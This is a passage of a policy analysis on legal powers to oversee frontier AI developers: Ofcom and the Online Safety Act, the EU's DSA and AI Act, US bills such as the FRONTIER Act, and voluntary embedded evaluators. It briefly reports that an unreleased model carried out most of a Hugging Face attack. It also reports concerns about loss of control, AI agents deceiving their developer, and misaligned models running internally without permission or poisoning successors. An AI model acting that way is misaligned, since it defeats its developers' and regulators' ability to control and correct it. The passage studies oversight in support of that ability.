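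The gap limits what Ofcom can find out as well as what it can punish. During its investigation of X, Ofcom could ask xAI for tests of Grok's filters, because they are relevant to X's duties. It would have a much weaker basis for asking the same of a company whose chatbot met all three conditions, since that company would have no duty for Ofcom to check. Ofcom might describe the request as research, but the company wouldn't commit a section 109 offence by ignoring it.

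Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults use chatbots. Several popular chatbots search the web, so the Act probably covers a good part of this use already. But a provider might be able to fall outside the Act by removing its chatbot's search feature, even though whether a chatbot searches the web has very little to do with how dangerous it is.

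### A power to amend the Act for AI

The UK government decided to close the gap by letting ministers change the law later. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, so that ministers can amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to cover "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. The law firm Wiggin quotes the purpose as "minimising or mitigating the risk of harms to individuals in the United Kingdom". The harms must come from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which are the listed crimes that online services must take active steps against.

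The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says ministers could use this power to make regulations giving Ofcom information-gathering and enforcement functions over generative AI services, similar to those it already has. A chatbot company could then have to answer information notices, and probably to host remote viewing and pay for skilled person's reports. The regulations could also cover a foreign service if people in the UK can use it and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

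Whether Ofcom could use these powers to investigate catastrophic risks depends on the list of priority offences. The list covers biological weapons fairly well, because it includes terrorism offences such as training someone to make or use them. Ofcom could plausibly ask a chatbot's provider for its biological-weapons evaluations, with transcripts, to check whether the chatbot could give terrorists useful instructions. The list covers hacking poorly. Breaking into a computer is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 but not a priority offence, so Ofcom would have to connect a hacking test to a listed crime such as fraud. The theft of model weights, or a model evading its developer's control, might involve neither illegal content nor a user committing a listed crime.

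The power also applies only to internet services, and to foreign ones only if people in the UK can use them. The Online Safety Act already exempts user-to-user and search services that a business runs purely as internal tools, and ministers would probably copy that exemption. A model that only its developer's staff can use would then remain outside the Act.

Ministers must consult before making regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft. In June 2026 the law firm Osborne Clarke wrote that the new Act only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots, and another firm, Stephenson Harwood, expected the government to follow with secondary legislation. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under the power by early December 2026, so the three conditions still applied.

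Some critics think the power gives ministers too much freedom. Tech Policy Press reported that ministers could amend any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Members of Parliament normally examine a new power to compel information line by line, but they can only accept or reject a draft regulation. The government answers that the new duties must correspond or be similar to existing ones. That requirement does limit ministers, but it would also make section 216A a poor basis for powers designed around frontier models.

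Another part of the Crime and Policing Act applies even where there is no service. It makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, and Osborne Clarke notes that this is aimed partly at AI models optimised for the purpose. Such a model is illegal even on a laptop with no users. The offence covers a very narrow kind of model and is a matter for the police rather than Ofcom, but Parliament can evidently write a rule about a model instead of a service.

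### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU has brought a chatbot under its strictest online safety rules without changing the law. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it is the first AI chatbot with this status. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

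The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT fits this definition because OpenAI has built web search into it. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it also answers many questions without searching.

The legal doubt concerns those other answers. If a user asks how to grow a pathogen and ChatGPT replies from the model alone, OpenAI could argue that no search engine was involved. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the DSA also requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", and think the chat function arguably is one. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission may examine the functions behind ChatGPT and, where applicable, related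 systems. The Commission seems to have the better argument about the model itself, since a model writes the answer even when a user searches.

Designation therefore gives the Commission some access to frontier AI. The systemic risks that OpenAI must assess include threats to public security, so the Commission could ask for tests of whether ChatGPT gives instructions for weapons. It could also order access to databases and algorithms, and outside researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data. Article 34 of the DSA also requires a new risk assessment before a company deploys a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. OpenAI could well have to do such an assessment before putting a much more capable model into ChatGPT, and the Commission could demand to see the assessment.

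Designation depends on audience size, which is a weakness. Roblox qualified with an estimated 46.6 million monthly users, but a laboratory that sold the world's most capable model to only 10,000 businesses wouldn't qualify. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* suggests that any assistant with live web search and a large European audience should expect designation. The Commission can withdraw the status if a service stays below 45 million users for a year.

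AI features such as Bing's chatbot don't need their own designation if they are inside a service the Commission has already designated. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using its access as a vetted researcher to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites.

### A model that nobody has released

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly, so the size of the audience doesn't matter. Its weak point is the period before release, because several of its definitions depend on the market:

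- A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many applications. The definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
- Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.
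- A provider is a person or company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market.

Under Article 2(8), the Act also doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before that point. On a plain reading, a developer that is still testing a model has no obligations to the AI Office for that model. The AI Office's powers to request documents and access apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, and the developer isn't yet the provider of this one.

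The Commission reads the Act more broadly. In its July 2025 guidelines, it says that a model's life cycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training. It treats any further development by the same company, before or after release, as part of that life cycle, and it expects providers of models with systemic risk to manage that risk throughout.

Parts of the Act support this view. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. According to the preamble, a developer can know this before training ends because it has to plan its computing power in advance. These rules would make little sense if the Act applied to a model only once it was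 released.

A developer could reply that the Commission's guidelines don't bind a court, and that Articles 52 and 55 apply only to a "provider", a term that depends on placing a model on the market. The Commission's reading still seems more sensible for a model that the developer is about to sell, since some of the danger comes before release. That reading is much harder to defend for a model that will never be on the market.

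A Californian company might train a new model from scratch, use it to write code and run experiments, and never offer it to anyone else. On the market reading, the company's duties never begin because it has never supplied the model. The life-cycle reading doesn't obviously change the result, because it makes the duties start earlier for a company that places a model on the market, which this company never does.

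The Commission would have to connect the internal model to something the company sells. It could show that both came from the same pre-training run. Developers often make several versions from one base model, and the Commission would regard an internal version without the usual refusals as part of the life cycle of the chatbot on sale. It could also point to what the company uses the model for. The preamble exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission infers that other internal uses can count as placing the model on the market.

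That inference leaves much room for dispute. A model that screens every message sent to a public chatbot is surely essential to the chatbot. A model that wrote most of the chatbot's code may also be essential, though the company could argue that its engineers would have written the code without it. A model that only runs experiments for next year's products probably isn't essential to the current chatbot.

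| How the company uses the model | Market reading | Life-cycle reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it for a release in June | Duties start in June | Duties start with pre-training |
| Keeps an internal version of a model already on sale | Disputed, since nobody outside receives that version | Covered as part of the same model |
| Uses a separately trained model as part of a public product | Covered, if the court accepts that this counts as supply | Covered |
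| Uses a separately trained model only for its own research | Not covered | Probably not covered |

If a model does reach the market, the plain reading mostly delays the AI Office's access rather than preventing it. Providers must keep documentation of training and testing, so after release the AI Office can ask what happened earlier. But by then some of the logs may be gone, and it is too late to prevent any harm done during internal use.

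The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research version, and the AI Office would have needed one of these connections to demand access to it. No court has ruled on the dispute. If the market reading prevails, EU law will have the same gap for models too dangerous to sell as SB 53's public reporting has, and developers will have an incentive to keep their most capable systems in-house.

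### Two notices to 4chan

A foreign company can fit the definition and still ignore the regulator. 4chan, an American discussion board whose users post anonymously, is a user-to-user service with British visitors. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice on 14 April 2025, asking for the assessment of the risk from illegal content that the Act already required it to have. 4chan hadn't replied by 10 June, when Ofcom opened an investigation.

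Six days later, Ofcom emailed 4chan the *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information* (2025), copying in its addresses for advertising, press and business enquiries. 4chan also didn't answer this second notice, which asked for its worldwide revenue. Ofcom needs that figure to work out the maximum fine.

In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring both notices, plus £100 a day until it complied. Ofcom limited the daily penalty to 60 days, so the total stopped at £26,000 even though 4chan stayed silent. That is about 0.14 percent of the £18 million that the Act allows, though a large company would presumably have faced a much larger fine. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* describes a further £520,000 in fines in March 2026, which were for missing age checks and other safety failures, not for ignoring the notices.

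4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that they relied on their constitutional rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. They also argued that Ofcom hadn't served some documents properly under the US-UK treaty on mutual assistance in criminal cases. The self-incrimination argument looks the weakest, because American courts have long held that companies don't have that right.

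District Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without deciding the constitutional questions. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that he dismissed it because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, is immune from such lawsuits. According to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*, Contreras wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

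Both sides claimed to have won. Ofcom said the court had acknowledged its right to investigate breaches of British law. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, emphasised a different part of the ruling, where Contreras noted that Ofcom would probably need an American court to enforce any judgment against companies with no operations abroad. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they don't have to enforce foreign penalties. Contreras's remarks weren't necessary to the decision, so they don't settle what a court would do if Ofcom tried to collect, but they are still a clear warning.

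Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, seems to have accepted it. She told MPs in October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it couldn't recover the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays a report of the same hearing, where Dawes said companies had paid only two of eleven fines. Four of the sites that hadn't paid had blocked British visitors, and three were running unchanged. Ofcom had counted 16 fines on six companies in March, so the eleven may group together several fines from one decision.

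### When the records and staff are abroad

A regulator in this position can turn to companies within its reach. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. These orders could put real pressure on 4chan, although people can get around a block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. A block also wouldn't give Ofcom the missing risk assessment. Ofcom could send notices to other companies in the UK that may have some of the information it needs. A payment processor might know a good deal about a site's revenue, for example, but only the site can hand over its internal documents.

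Asking another government for help is slower and less certain. The treaty with the United States covers criminal cases, and the American authorities would be unlikely to help if they saw a demand as censorship. According to Tsai, two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign regulators over such demands.

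Most American companies answer Ofcom anyway. According to Byrne, only four of about 200 American platforms that received its demands refused, and since he represents all four, he has no obvious reason to understate the resistance. Larger companies tend to challenge the demands in court rather than refuse them. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that a court rejected the three companies' challenge to Ofcom's requests for data on content moderation because they hadn't shown that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. Companies that sue over a notice have in practice accepted that they must obey it if they lose.

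Article 54 of the EU's AI Act reduces the problem by requiring a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and provide it to the AI Office on request. This gives the office access to the main documents, but not to the weights, the raw logs or the engineers.

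### Leverage over a frontier developer

4chan told the American court that it had no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad. By contrast, the leading AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices in London and paying customers across Europe, and ChatGPT's European service is based in Ireland, according to StartupCafe's *Roblox, ChatGPT (OpenAI) și Reddit, desemnate drept platforme online foarte mari*. A regulator can collect a fine from local bank accounts and customers' payments. A senior manager may also live within reach of its courts, whereas one who lives in California could in practice be prosecuted only after extradition.

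This leverage is limited by what a company would lose by leaving the market. For example, a developer with worldwide revenue of £20 billion might earn 4 percent of it in the UK and 15 percent in the EU.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Local revenue per year | £800 million | £3 billion |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or £2 billion | 3 percent under the AI Act, or £600 million |
| Fine as a share of local revenue | Two and a half years | About ten weeks |

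The UK has the larger maximum fine, but a developer that expected to pay it might save money by leaving the country. The EU's maximum is smaller but a more credible threat, because almost no developer would give up the European market to avoid it. In practice, Ofcom rarely fines anyone close to the maximum, and a developer would also be reluctant to lose its London researchers. Still, the comparison suggests that a country can't make up for a smaller market just by raising its fines.

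A local office doesn't guarantee that a regulator can get the records it needs. An American developer's British staff may sell subscriptions or do research without access to the logs of a test in California. Ofcom's notice would go to the provider, which could be the American parent, and the British subsidiary could truthfully say that it didn't have the records. The parent would then have to decide whether to hand them over, and would be most reluctant if they contained trade secrets or exposed it to lawsuits at home.

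Developers that publish their weights are harder to compel. A Chinese laboratory with no European customers could release a frontier model for anyone to download. If the release counts as a commercial activity, the AI Act applies, but the Commission would have no European revenue to take or subscriptions to suspend. It could ask websites in Europe to remove the files, though copies would remain elsewhere.

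Excluding a company from the market is also a much weaker remedy for the harms that frontier AI oversight is meant to prevent. When a discussion board blocks British visitors, most of the harm that concerned Ofcom stops. But a developer that withdraws its chatbot from the UK can keep training and using models at home, and anyone who steals the weights can attack British targets from anywhere. A ban on ChatGPT in Australia would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of the Medicare portal.

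## Extending existing law or writing new powers

A legislature that wants officials to oversee frontier models can amend its existing online safety law or pass a separate one. If it amends the existing law, it can rely on an established regulator whose information requests most large companies already answer. Drafters could design a separate law around the models and their risks, but they would need to find or build an institution to enforce it.

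### Adapting the laws that exist

The argument for extension runs as follows:

1. Notices, tests, expert reports and inspections have nothing in particular to do with online content.
2. What confines them is the purpose for which a regulator may use them and the list of companies it may use them on.
3. A legislature can amend both the purpose and the list.
4. A legislature can therefore adapt existing law to frontier AI without inventing new powers.

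The powers seem fairly easy to move between industries. Ofcom's skilled person's report closely resembles the one British financial regulators use on banks, and an information notice would work as well for the results of a hacking test as for figures about a child's feed.

Ofcom's information powers are also limited by the kinds of access they allow, not only by their purpose and the list of companies they cover. If Parliament added AI laboratories to the Act and dangerous capabilities to Ofcom's functions, Ofcom could watch a company's staff operate a frontier model, but it still couldn't fine-tune the model or attack it thousands of times. Parliament could amend the Act to allow both, but that would still create a new power.

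Legislatures can amend these laws, and governments have already started to extend them to AI. British ministers can now extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, Australia applied its safety expectations to generative AI in 2024, and the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules without amending the law. All of these changes concern products that the public can use, so they are weak evidence that a legislature would extend an online safety law to a model that its developer never releases.

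The most serious objection to extending existing law is that a power to check compliance is useless unless the company has duties to comply with. If Parliament made AI laboratories regulated companies and changed nothing else, Ofcom couldn't order a skilled person's report on how well a laboratory protects its model weights, because the laboratory would have no duty to protect them. Parliament would still have to decide how secure the weights must be, which capabilities a developer must test for and how much risk is too much. Those decisions are the hardest part of writing an AI law, so extending existing law would save much less work than it appears to.

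The objection doesn't apply to every power. Ofcom can send information notices for research, and the FTC in the United States can order companies to answer questions for a general study. A government that doesn't yet know what duties to impose may reasonably want to gather information first, although it couldn't make a company fix any problems it found.

Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister in charge when the UK government produced its plans for online safety law, still defends the Act's design. In November 2026 he told a House of Lords committee that a list of dos and don'ts for platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written, and that a general duty of care was the better choice (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act* (2026)). Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law who had helped persuade him of this, warned the committee that an entirely new regime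 would discourage companies from complying with the current one and cause another delay.

Both were talking about online safety rather than frontier models, and Woods said that the Act deals with only "a particular segment of the market". Part of their reasoning still applies to frontier AI. A general duty on developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risk would probably stay useful for longer than a list of required tests. The worry about disrupting current compliance matters much less, since Parliament could pass an AI law without changing the Online Safety Act.

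Their evidence also gives a reason to doubt that extending existing law is the better option. Woods observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as removing illegal content and checking ages, and Wright thought the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. If Ofcom is cautious with broad wording about social media, it will probably be at least as cautious with similar wording about AI. An amendment would therefore need to name model weights, model versions without safeguards and unreleased models.

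### Starting again from the model

The argument for new powers begins with what overseers need:

1. Some of the worst risks arise before release, so oversight has to start during development.
2. Models and safeguards keep changing, so oversight has to be continuous.
3. The evidence includes trade secrets and dangerous information, so officials have to handle it securely.
4. Overseers need to examine a model, whereas online safety law is about services.
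5. Frontier AI therefore needs powers written for it.

The point about timing is well supported. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. It also warns that long before release, a misaligned model might set itself up to run inside the company without permission or try to poison its successor. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but an unreleased model did carry out most of the Hugging Face attack.

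The UK Act's duty to assess risks before a significant change doesn't solve this, because it applies only to a service that already exists.

The needs for ongoing access and for protecting secrets are weaker reasons for a new law. Ofcom can send as many notices as it can justify, and the Commission has ordered X to preserve a year's worth of documents. Regulators already handle trade secrets, and in Ofcom's case unlawful disclosure can be prosecuted. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team read it on site, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share directly. Neither arrangement needs a statute, although the AI summaries would need careful checking, as the Hugging Face investigators found.

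The difference between a model and a service is a much better reason for writing new powers, but a law about models alone would also be too narrow. Apollo notes that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to an alarming result. A regulator could test the weights thoroughly and miss all of this. The most useful legal target is probably the developer, including everything it does with its models.

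Defenders of extension can reply that the EU has already reused many of its online safety powers to regulate AI. Under both the DSA and the AI Act, the Commission can request information, examine the company's system, accept binding commitments and impose fines. Once the legislature had written duties for models, the Commission could enforce them with a very similar sequence of powers.

This is an inference from the two texts, not an account of how they were drafted. Christoph calls DSA enforcement the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its tools, but he compares the commitments procedure to EU competition law, so both laws may have drawn on that earlier source. The AI Act also differs from the DSA in that it gives the Commission no right to enter a model developer's premises, and its power to evaluate a model goes well beyond watching an algorithm run.

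The reply still somewhat weakens the case for starting again, because drafters can borrow most of the procedure even though they need new duties, new definitions and a right to use the model. Experienced staff are harder to borrow. Christoph points out that the Commission's DSA team had years of experience in competition cases and a larger staff than the AI Office has. It opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties starting in August 2023, but even so, none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

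In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. If the bill covered unreleased models, it would solve the problem that hacking tests on them fall outside Ofcom's functions. But a bill that had to deal with every serious effect of AI on human rights would take longer to write than one about a few developers, and a regulator with such a wide remit might have little time for frontier models. The committee's position is compatible with Wright's, because Parliament could keep the Online Safety Act for services and make another body responsible for models.

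### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would regulate companies that train frontier models, whether or not they release them. According to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues. A company would become a frontier developer once it started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its duties would then grow with its size:

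- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the day of release, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It could redact the public version, but would have to send the full one to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Each year it would hire an outside auditor to check whether it was following its own safety framework.
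- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. This verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, and not just whether it kept its promises.

The verifier would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't see a finding first and persuade the verifier to soften it. If the verifier later realised that a favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident. These rules deal fairly well with the worry that a yearly audit goes out of date.

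The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had happened. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's SB 53 requires death or injury in both cases. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, whether or not the agents had deceived it.

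The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison. An overseer who finds something alarming in an unreleased model needs a way to stop the company from using it.

The bill's access rules are less impressive. Verifiers would be entitled to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information they reasonably need. This list omits weights, but a later section includes weights, training data and source code among the kinds of access that states could no longer require for audits. A developer could use this difference to argue that "systems" doesn't include the weights. Using the same list in both places would easily fix this.

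Officials would also have no right to run the model themselves. They could demand the verifier's full report and supporting materials, but if the verifier had tested the model poorly, the Under Secretary's main remedy would be to order another assessment or revoke the verifier's licence. The developer would choose its verifier from the licensed organisations, which would give verifiers some reason to be lenient.

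Another problem is the standard that verifiers would apply, which is that a developer's safeguards must be good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The DSA's auditors largely lack a standard, so verifiers would be better off in that respect. But a verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a very small chance of an engineered epidemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

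The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. California and New York would probably argue that the obligations in their existing laws aren't new, and developers would argue that they are. State attorneys general could still choose to receive many of the federal reports and could sue over breaches.

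None of this is close to happening. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it was still with them in early September. Even if it became law, the largest developers could wait up to a year after the first available verifier was licensed before hiring one.

### Weights for the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much blunter law, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the developer of any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. On request, the developer would have to give the Secretary of Energy whatever the programme needed, which could include the system's code, training data, weights, and details of its design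 and training.

The duty could start when a company took steps to begin a training run, so the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for a release. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day and couldn't release the system. The department would run classified tests with teams as skilled as serious attackers. It would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

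The bill bans release only by companies that don't participate or don't provide what the Secretary asks for, so a developer could comply fully, fail every test and still release its model. This follows from the bill's stated purpose, which is to gather evidence so that Congress can decide what to regulate. That purpose is a direct answer to the claim that an information power is useless without a duty about risk. The bill's weakness is that officials could learn that a model was extremely dangerous and have no power under the bill to keep it off the market.

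| | FRONTIER Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Public report by release; full version to the Under Secretary | The government runs its own tests |
| The model | Verifier's access to "systems" | Weights and code to the Secretary of Energy on request |
| Training details | What the verifier reasonably needs | Training data and details on request |
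| Incidents | Report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours | No duty to report |
| Refusal | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day, and no release |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Yes, in an emergency | No |

Handing over the weights would avoid any argument about what access means. It would also create a second copy that thieves could target, and the bill has no rules on how the department should store that copy or when to delete it. The department runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is better equipped to guard secrets than most agencies. Still, the FRONTIER Act's approach seems better for routine oversight, because outsiders would normally work with material that stays at the company. The ideal law might combine that approach with a right for officials to test the model directly when they distrust a verifier's report.

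The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also appears to have gone no further than committee. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) listed the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### Embedded evaluators

While these bills were pending, developers began to offer deep access voluntarily. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

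Anthropic was the first to act. It had already named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

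OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has six people and four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The other two groups are Transluce and Goodfire, whose researchers will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

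For the first stage of its work, Apollo is to receive selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. No online safety regulator could demand all of that from an AI developer. METR's access to Anthropic also began quickly, within five weeks of Amodei's proposal.

Mowshowitz nevertheless argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each group "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the assignment, which is less than employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. He seems right that the terms fall short of the promise. He still welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators.

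Anthropic and OpenAI also have some control over what evaluators publish. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text but redacts confidential information.

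Apollo's agreement shows how much such details matter. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are considerably better than those of the Hugging Face investigation. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers ignored a warning in a meeting, and there was no written record, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

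A regulator with Ofcom's powers could require the engineer and the managers to attend interviews, and anyone who knowingly gave false information could be prosecuted. Employees under a voluntary scheme have less reason to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, a cautious employee would probably hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to staff but wouldn't specifically protect staff from dismissal for what they said.

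Accenture also has conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The rule is sensible, but nobody can enforce it under a voluntary scheme. The FRONTIER Act would make independence from the AI industry a condition of a verifier's licence.

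President Trump favours leaving this to the companies and has praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports embedded evaluation but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A law could guarantee access and require the company to respond to the findings, but it couldn't supply enough skilled people.

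Goyal and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. A statute could narrow that trade-off. An evaluator that needs the company's goodwill to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, whereas a licensed verifier could insist on the same access by law. A statute would also cover developers that never volunteered for evaluation.

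For now, the voluntary agreements are most useful as a test of what to put in a statute. If Apollo reports what evidence it lacked and which questions it couldn't answer, legislators will have a good list of the access rights that the agreements failed to secure.
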